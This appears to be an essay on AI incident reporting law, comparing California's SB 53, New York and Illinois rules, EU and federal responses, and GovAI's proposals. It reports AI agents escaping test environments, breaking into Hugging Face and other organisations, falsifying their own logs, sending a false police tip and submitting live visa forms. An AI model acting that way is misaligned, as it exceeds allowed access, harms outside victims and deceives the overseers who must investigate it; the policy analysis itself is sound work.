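In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered the information they had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), although some accounts call this an investigation. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

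### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The RAISE Act copies California's definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta say the definition in SB 315 is essentially the same.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
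| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | DIGIT, a new state office that monitors incidents | State authorities |
| Internal testing | Covered if the required harm results; deception in a test designed to elicit it is excluded | Same approach | Same approach |

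The shorter deadline in these states is an improvement, since 15 days is a long time when a model may still be active on someone else's network. But it would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta write that no known breakout has clearly met the shared definition, so developers may never have to file a report under the new deadline.

A reporting deadline also does little until the company notices the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit would have affected only the time between detection and notification. It would have mattered more when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public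 health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox.

Matias and Zhang add that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for describing or analysing AI incidents. A developer that publishes a model's weights may be unable to see what happens to the copies. Matias and Zhang propose extending reporting to every company in the chain that deploys a model. This would suit an open model that a hospital or bank runs itself, but two companies might each assume the other had filed the report.

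The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the three states' approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed technical rules can. The breach does not refute this argument, because a transparency law can let companies choose their own safeguards and still require them to report when a model breaks into someone else's computer despite those safeguards.

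### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch new models while training and evaluating them, to catch serious misbehaviour such as hacking into a computer or reading confidential data. They would also have to keep tighter cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

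These duties address the breach more directly than a shorter deadline would, because monitoring might reveal an escape before the victim does. But unless California also changes its definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect and stop a similar break-in and lawfully not report it to the state.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI said that stronger security had required substantial engineering work and delayed research, and a start-up would find the extra work and delays harder to manage. California could reduce the problem by limiting the new duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as SB 53 already does for many of its requirements. Kimura accepts that the safeguards may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

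California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. SB 53 lets him seek penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. The investigation could therefore find a violation even if OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, says it is uncertain whether companies comply with the law at all.

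A private lawsuit filed by the end of September seeks to hold OpenAI liable for what its agents do and to obtain a court order stopping them from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit. A criminal case looks less promising because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

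### Federal demands without a federal statute

No federal statute generally requires an AI developer to disclose dangerous behaviour by its models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that several older laws apply to particular consequences. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. If a model breaks out of containment but the developer finds no exposed data or loss to investors, the developer may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone.

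In October, President Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. This came after Anthropic revealed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, had submitted 20 incomplete applications on a live State Department website. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to disclose incidents and remedy harm. The demand puts political pressure on companies, particularly those that sell to the government, but it does not create a legal duty with a definition of an incident, a deadline and a penalty.

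A day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the controls its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. This definition fits the breach far better than SB 53's does. It excludes attacks that an outsider causes by feeding the agent malicious instructions, because the agent did not cross the boundary on its own.

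By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was a control incident as soon as the models left the test environment. OpenAI would not have needed to estimate deaths or property damage before deciding to report it. The guidance also covers near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It calls on developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before resuming work. Hoefer expects these records to help regulators, evaluators, insurers and courts. But the guidance is voluntary, and a company has less reason to follow it the more it has to hide.

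Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would instead impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Ro Khanna, one of the California representatives who opposed SB 1047, does not regret it and wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate the training method he blames for the breach. The reporting bill would do most to close the gap the breach exposed, because under a duty of care a company could investigate its own failure in private until an official asked about it.

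### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published proposals for repairing the state and European regimes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* starts from the fact that the public learned of recent incidents through outside researchers, victims, government evaluators and developers' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that governments:

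1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

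Near-miss reporting appeals in AI for the same reasons as in transport. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also counts near misses as incidents. The objection is the burden, as with NHTSA's crash reports. Developers run huge numbers of tests, many of them meant to elicit misbehavior, and an agency could receive thousands of reports about blocked attempts to open a forbidden file.

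The burden of reporting is a reason to define near misses carefully. A law could require a prompt report when a model gets past at least one important control and only luck or a last safeguard prevents access to an outside system. Developers could log lesser cases and send a summary every few months. They should have to report any break-in at another organisation, however small the damage and whether or not the model has been released. That rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, without requiring a report each time a model solves a hacking exercise inside the test.

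Requiring companies to report incidents during training and evaluation could discourage them from looking for danger, since a developer that runs demanding tests will find more to report. SB 53's exclusion for tests that deliberately elicit deception is a sensible answer, but it has no good justification once a test affects outsiders who never agreed to take part.

The inquiry by METR and Redwood shows why GovAI wants independent investigations. OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. They still found important evidence, including the falsified logs, but they could not answer Calvin's question about what OpenAI knew and when. The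 investigators of the 2018 Uber crash had no such restrictions and could blame the company's management.

Independent investigators would need access to unreleased models, internal records and details of security flaws, which are valuable to thieves and foreign governments. Few people outside the developers have the skills to investigate, and some of those who do may hope to work for the companies they examine. These risks justify vetting investigators, restricting what they publish and keeping a permanent public team, but they don't justify letting the company under investigation decide which questions are off limits.

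Better tracing would have let Hugging Face find out sooner whose models had attacked it. It might also have settled the RubyGems dispute, in which OpenAI could not confirm researchers' accusations against its agents. For example, a developer could attach an identifier to its agents' internet traffic. But an agent that can escape a test may be able to remove the identifier, and people who run open models could remove it deliberately. Tracing is therefore likely to work better for accidents at large developers than for attacks by criminals.

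Because the agents falsified their logs, a law that only required developers to preserve those logs would leave investigators with an altered record. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Developers should keep at least one copy of the records where the agents cannot change it. Full records of long tests may be costly to store and may contain personal data, so the law would need to limit how long developers must keep them.

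GovAI's safe harbour is the most contentious proposal. A candid report might explain which safeguard failed and when engineers learned of it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same facts against the company. A company's lawyers will therefore advise it to write as little as possible. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier proposed protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

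If the protection is too broad, a reckless company could escape responsibility by reporting quickly, and a victim such as Hugging Face might lose the evidence it needs to recover its costs. A better safe harbour would stop courts from using the report itself to prove fault, but let victims sue on evidence from elsewhere, as they can after an air crash. Late or misleading reports should lose the protection, since a company may leave out important facts when its permits are at stake, as Cruise did when it omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. GovAI proposes a pilot, which is a sensible way to find out whether legal risk is what stops companies from reporting.

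The final recommendation, to share lessons across the industry, could spread a method of escape along with the fix. Developers may also object to telling competitors how their test systems work. An agency could reduce both problems by collecting the full reports and telling other developers only the type of weakness and how to fix it. Existing laws do not provide for this. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn, while California will publish only anonymised totals and summaries. Under either set of rules, Anthropic, Google or Meta could repeat an error that OpenAI had already found and fixed.

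## Which incidents lead to rules

The FCC extended an old law to cloned voices 18 days after a robocall faked President Biden's voice. In the Netherlands, about four years passed before a regulator began to examine the model that had flagged some of the parents wrongly accused of benefits fraud. The scale of the harm does not explain the difference, since the call reached thousands of people and Australia's Robodebt scheme assigned false debts to more than 400,000.

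### The six cases compared

The table measures the time from a starting event to one main rule in each case: from the Tempe crash to NHTSA's reporting order, from the start of the Dutch model in 2013 to the AI Act's high-risk duties, from the Biden call to the FCC's ruling, from Sewell Setzer's death to California's SB 243, and from the launch of X's edit button to the EU's ban on nudification tools. It counts the Hugging Face case from the company's disclosure of the break-in, but no binding rule has followed yet.

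| | Self-driving cars | Welfare decisions | Cloned voices | Chatbots and suicide | Grok's images | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Sudden death | False debts over several years | False information about voting | Deaths after months of private chats | Public sexual humiliation | Break-in at a company |
| Identifiable victims | One woman | Hundreds of thousands of people, most unaware of each other | Biden and the people called | Named teenagers | Many women and children, mostly unnamed | One company |
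| Ease of attribution | Easy, from the car's data | Hard for anyone outside the agency | About a month to find who ordered the call | Easy to find the chatbot, hard to prove it caused a death | Easy, because Grok posted the images itself | Hard until OpenAI came forward |
| Existing regulator | NHTSA and state agencies | Privacy regulator | FCC | None specific to chatbots | Ofcom and the European Commission | California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office |
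| Instrument | Order under an old statute | Fines under privacy law, later a new statute | New reading of an old statute | New state statute | Amendment to the AI Act | Voluntary guidance, and inquiries under existing law |
| First official act | Days | About 4 years | 1 day | 11 months | 12 days | At most 25 days |
| Enactment | 39 months | About 11 years | 18 days | 20 months | 6 months | None after almost 5 months |
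| Duties in force | 39 months | About 14 years, if the EU keeps to its new date | 18 days | 22 months | 11 months | None |

Counting from other dates changes the figures but not the broad picture. California's governor signed the election deepfake laws 53 days after the Harris video, and signed Adam's Law 17 months after Adam Raine died. The AI Act's high-risk duties will take effect almost seven years after the Dutch cabinet fell in January 2021, though the scandal may not have been the reason for them. Australia's new disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026, more than 11 years after Robodebt began.

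### Testing the explanations

An existing law lets officials act quickly, but they may choose not to. The FCC and NHTSA both used statutes much older than the incidents, yet NHTSA took 39 months and relied on voluntary guidance in the meantime. A pending bill seems to help as much as an existing law. California's legislators rewrote pending bills after the Harris video, and the EU's legislators added their ban to a proposal about something else.

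These cases offer little evidence that governments write rules faster when a single company is responsible. OpenAI announced within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure that its own models had carried out the attack, but developers still have no new binding duty. The FCC, by contrast, ruled before investigators knew who had ordered the Biden call.

Incidents with named victims did not lead to the fastest rules. Rules took 39 months after the Tempe crash and 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death. The EU's ban after the Grok images applied within a year, although most of the people in the images remain anonymous. Victims' families seem to have influenced what rules contain more than how quickly they arrive. For example, the record-keeping duty in Adam's Law addresses a complaint by Setzer's mother.

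Harm to children fits the pattern better. The two cases in which an AI system directly harmed children both led to new statutes in under two years. But both also involved sex or suicide and well-known companies, so they can't show that harm to children was the reason for the statutes.

The best evidence on how cost affects rulemaking comes from the EU, where one regulation banned nudification tools and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The ban costs most companies little, because few want to sell such tools. The duties would have required paperwork and testing from many employers, banks and public agencies. Cost is not the whole explanation, though, because only the ban followed a recent scandal.

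The effect of organised advocates is hard to judge from these cases because all six had some. The effect of elections is also hard to judge, because only the cloned-voice case was about an election, and the people imitated were politicians, who had a personal reason to act whether or not an election was near. Six cases cannot separate seven explanations, especially when all six were included because officials did something about them. Harms that drew a weaker response are a better test.

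### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face-recognition software to search a collection of photographs for people who look like a picture of a suspect, and the person it ranks highest may be innocent. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in the United States in recent years. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail because of a false match and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

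In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead. Police in the city of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. At this stage, he also denied the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. According to the complaint, the police department already had a policy that a face recognition match was only a lead and could not establish identity by itself.

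These arrests have most of the features that are supposed to lead to rules. The victims are known by name, the harm is serious, the police force responsible is known, and the remedy is easy, since officers need only find other evidence before they arrest someone. Some American states and cities restrict police use of the technology, but Congress has passed no general law on it. This suggests that these features are not enough to produce rules.

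The response has probably been weak partly because each arrest looks like one officer's mistake. Courts handle the cases separately, often years later, much as Australia's appeals tribunal corrected individual Robodebt debts without stopping the scheme. A legislature that wants to act must also regulate the police, who can resist more easily than the maker of a nudification app.

### Biased hiring software and Local Law 144

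Employers use software to score or filter job applicants. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, so people can detect bias against a group only by comparing the results for many applicants. No single event or victim draws public attention to it. New York City still regulated this software, after years of efforts to make the city's own algorithms more transparent. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

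New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply with it.

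*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since they may not have used such software, may have sent the notice by email, or may have decided that the law did not cover their tool. Employers largely decide this themselves, because the law covers a tool only if its score outweighs every other factor, overrules other conclusions or is the only thing considered. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

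Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to withhold bad results, which could help rejected applicants sue. In a related study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found a larger collection of 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This less reassuring result is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if just one is below 0.8.

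Missing data made even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that the tool in the earlier example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their ratio 0.67. If all were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

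Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 relies on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to make one. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The city's helpline also sent 75% of the staff's test calls to the wrong place. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

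### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried to regulate hiring software and other AI before any single scandal forced it to. Its AI Act of May 2024 required organisations using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, health care and public benefits, to take steps to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025.

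The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged it in federal court. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the Act while a replacement was pending. On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which repealed the country's first broad AI law before it took effect.

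Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, which the Trump administration and the EU's decision to delay its own rules had reinforced. Opposition in the legislature had almost vanished by the final votes, which were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations must tell people when they use automated decision-making technology, and must explain its role within 30 days of a decision against someone. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The law covers any technology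 that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision, so it would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging. But a rejected applicant still cannot tell from the explanation whether the software rejects one group more often than another, which is the harm the original Act was meant to prevent.

The two hiring laws suggest that legislators can act without a dramatic incident but find it harder to make the rule last or to enforce it. New York City's law let employers avoid its requirements, and the city rarely checked whether they complied. In Colorado, companies could say exactly what the Act would cost them, but most of the people it would have protected did not know they would benefit.

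### What incident databases add

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. In about 45% of them, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system. In 9.4%, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, and four-fifths of these incidents involved deepfakes.

Editors had marked 48 incidents as having received a response. Of these, 33% had one known organisation behind them and 29% had nobody identifiable. About 4% of all incidents with one known organisation behind them received a response, compared with 15% of those with nobody identifiable.

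The editors had meant to record official statements from developers and deployers, but only five of the 163 reports they marked contained one. Others contained remarks to journalists that shifted the blame, or recorded what victims, parents and legislators did. In October 2023, for example, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude pictures of its students were circulating. Parents organised, one student lobbied in Washington, and state and federal politicians proposed new laws. Richards and colleagues think people demanded legislation because they had no other remedy. This is plausible, though it rests on a small number of incidents.

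Richards and colleagues recorded only one response to incidents where governments had harmed the public. It came in Detroit, where the police changed their use of face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Richards and colleagues call the lack of debate worrying, given how serious the harms were.

Harms also differ in how they cluster over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that health agencies developed to follow epidemics with incomplete data. Press-reported incidents with self-driving cars jumped after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018, then returned to their earlier level within 6 to 12 months. Deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data, even after the researchers adjusted for press attention and the spread of deepfake tools. They measured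 that spread by the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but popularity there is only a rough guide to how many people use the tools.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to whether officials can reach the people responsible. A few companies with government permits run self-driving cars, whereas anonymous users around the world hold copies of deepfake software. These findings seem to contradict those of Richards and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. An incident without a culprit may create more demand for a law, but a law works better against a company that officials can find. Legislators may therefore feel the most pressure over the harms they are least able to stop. Grok was an exception because one company both made and published the images.

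Most of these data come from the press, and Abraham and colleagues tested how much that matters. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, so the researchers compared those reports with the database's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, which could still be chance. Press coverage was therefore almost no help in identifying when collisions became more frequent.

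Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and the database's entries are almost all in English. A handful of volunteers have submitted hundreds of reports each, so their interests also affect the totals. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses 1,123 incidents from the same database and therefore describes them as publicly visible failures, not a census. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists similar weaknesses. It also observes that the harmed child is often not the person using the system, as with Grok, so rules designed around users can fail to protect the victim.

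Incident databases provide limited evidence about what causes regulation, because press coverage both determines which incidents they record and brings incidents to legislators' attention. If recorded incidents and new laws increase together, the cause may be more harm or just more press coverage.

### Are vivid events a bad guide?

Critics of rules written after dramatic events can cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1973 finding that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued that this tendency can distort public policy. Each retelling of a frightening story makes the danger seem more likely, campaigners have reasons to keep retelling it, and a government may spend heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one.

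Hindsight makes the problem worse. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical event turned out rated that outcome as more likely than did people who hadn't been told. After a disaster, the warning signs look obvious, so drafters may target the exact sequence of events that led to it and overlook other ways the system could fail. Legislators also gain from being seen to act, whether or not the rule works. The requirement that companion chatbots give users reminders every three hours may be an example.

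The cases support the critics' view of which harms get attention. The fake Biden calls drew a federal ruling within weeks, while Robodebt went on for years. Abraham and colleagues' mileage data show no rise in the rate of press-reported self-driving incidents between late 2020 and late 2024. Readers of crash stories could easily have thought the cars were getting more dangerous when there were just more of them.

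The critics are less convincing when they imply that rules would be better if written without a vivid event. Local Law 144 followed no famous case, and it is at least as easy to call symbolic as the chatbot reminders. Rules based on forecasts can also fail to cover the harms that occur. SB 53's drafters prepared for catastrophes, and officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. Britain's planned ban on single-purpose nudification apps would not have covered Grok.

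Incidents also persuade people who weren't convinced by forecasts. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but asked the state for stricter rules a month after the Hugging Face breach. Investigators can also learn technical details from an incident that a forecast can't supply, as they did after the Tempe crash.

A dramatic event therefore does not reliably show which harm is largest, but it can provide good evidence of how a system fails if someone investigates before the drafting is finished. California rewrote AB 2839 within weeks of the Harris video, and the law failed in court. Officials have to look for less visible harms. New York's Comptroller found the 17 possible violations of the hiring law without any scandal, by rereading audits the city had already checked.

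## How to write rules for systems that keep changing

Developers replace AI models every few months, while a statute can stay unchanged for decades. A legislature that drafts a rule after an incident has to decide which systems the rule covers, which events companies must report, and who can revise the text when the technology changes.

### Scope by purpose, capability or effect

A rule can define its scope by purpose, meaning what a company built or sold a system to do. It can also use capability, meaning what the system can do, or effect, meaning what happens when people use it. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI systems from making sexual images of real people without their consent. It could write the rule in three ways:

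- Purpose: no company may offer an AI system intended to make such images.
- Capability: no company may offer an AI system that is able to make such images.
- Effect: a company whose AI system makes such an image must compensate the person shown and correct the fault.

The table applies each version to an app that only undresses people in photographs, a general chatbot that can edit pictures, and an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights so that anyone can run and alter a copy.

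| | Undressing app | General chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Covered, unless the operator adds other functions and advertises those | Not covered, however many images it makes | Not covered, though a version that someone retrains and sells for this use would be |
| Capability | Covered | Covered, even if its filters block almost every request | Covered for as long as users can retrain it to make the images |
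| Effect | Covered once it has a victim | Covered whenever its filters fail | Covered on paper, but the developer cannot see the images or recall the copies |

The purpose version has the same weakness as Britain's planned ban, which would have missed Grok. The capability version covers too much. Two chatbots might each receive 10,000 requests a day for sexual images of real people. One blocks 99.9% of them and produces 10 images, while the other blocks 10% and produces 9,000. Both can make the images, so both break the rule, and the careful company gains nothing from its filters. It could comply only by refusing to edit pictures of people.

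Under the effect version, the careless company would owe compensation for 900 times as many images as the careful one. But the rule applies only after the system has harmed someone, and a victim who finds a fake picture in a group chat may have no way to tell which system made it. Defining a rule's scope by effect works better for public benefits, because one agency makes the decision and the recipient knows who stopped the payment.

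A legislature can also combine the versions, as the EU's ban does by joining a purpose test to a capability test that excuses companies with adequate safeguards. It would also make sense to match the test to what each party controls. The app's operator chooses its purpose, and the chatbot's owner can measure how often its filters fail. The developer of an open-weight model can take precautions only before publication, such as keeping sexual images out of the training data and checking how much retraining it takes to defeat the safeguards. After publication, whoever alters or misuses a copy should be responsible for the effect.

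### When a general assistant counts as a companion

California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The definition covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes like customer service or technical assistance, game characters that cannot discuss subjects like self-harm, and some voice-controlled speakers.

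A general assistant that a student uses for algebra can also respond sympathetically when the student mentions a painful break-up, and may refer to it the following week. The assistant meets every part of SB 243's definition, even if its developer never sold it as a companion. People use it for more than work, so the exemptions don't apply. The law therefore covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. A test based on a product's purpose would probably have missed ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used. New York's 2025 companion law is closer to such a test. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship, so the maker of a homework assistant can argue that it designed the product for something else.

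Under California's broader wording, a company that builds a tutoring bot on another developer's model could become subject to the law when that developer releases a more sociable version, even if the company has changed nothing itself. The legislature could instead limit the duties to products that many people actually use for long personal conversations, but a company would then have to examine its users' private chats to find out whether it was covered.

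### The 10^26 line

SB 53 defines its scope by training computation and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) to train. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

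Engineers often estimate the computation for the main training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. With 35 trillion tokens, it takes 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The main attraction of the threshold is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts.

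SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is already starting to miss frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes training after the main run, so it covers roughly the same computation as SB 53's threshold. A commenter there guesses that the largest Claude models did exceed the threshold.

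If the commenter is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to models above the law's threshold.

| Duty | Which companies | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | All frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
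| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Protect whistleblowers who work on safety | All frontier developers | Not tied to a particular release |

Suppose a large company trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then used improved methods to train a second with 7 × 10^25 that is better at hacking. SB 53 requires a transparency report on the older model but not on the newer one. If the newer model escaped a test and someone died as a result, the law would not require the company to report it. A competitor that had trained only the second kind of model would not count as a frontier developer.

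Lawmakers had worried about the opposite problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing could bring a growing number of developers within the law. A fixed threshold can have both problems at once, covering mediocre models from companies with plenty of hardware and missing excellent ones from companies with better methods. Lawmakers kept the threshold even though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which used the same figure, and written that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to the California Assembly.

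To address opponents' concerns about SB 53, California legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025). Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Such a company must still report incidents, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

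One remedy is to lower the threshold. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations because it could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A revenue threshold would address much of that objection. But a lower computation threshold would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 10^25 two years later.

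A simpler fix would be to apply a large frontier developer's duties to all its most capable models, regardless of how much computation went into them. This would treat the two models in the example the same way without imposing the duties on any start-ups.

### Alternatives to counting computation

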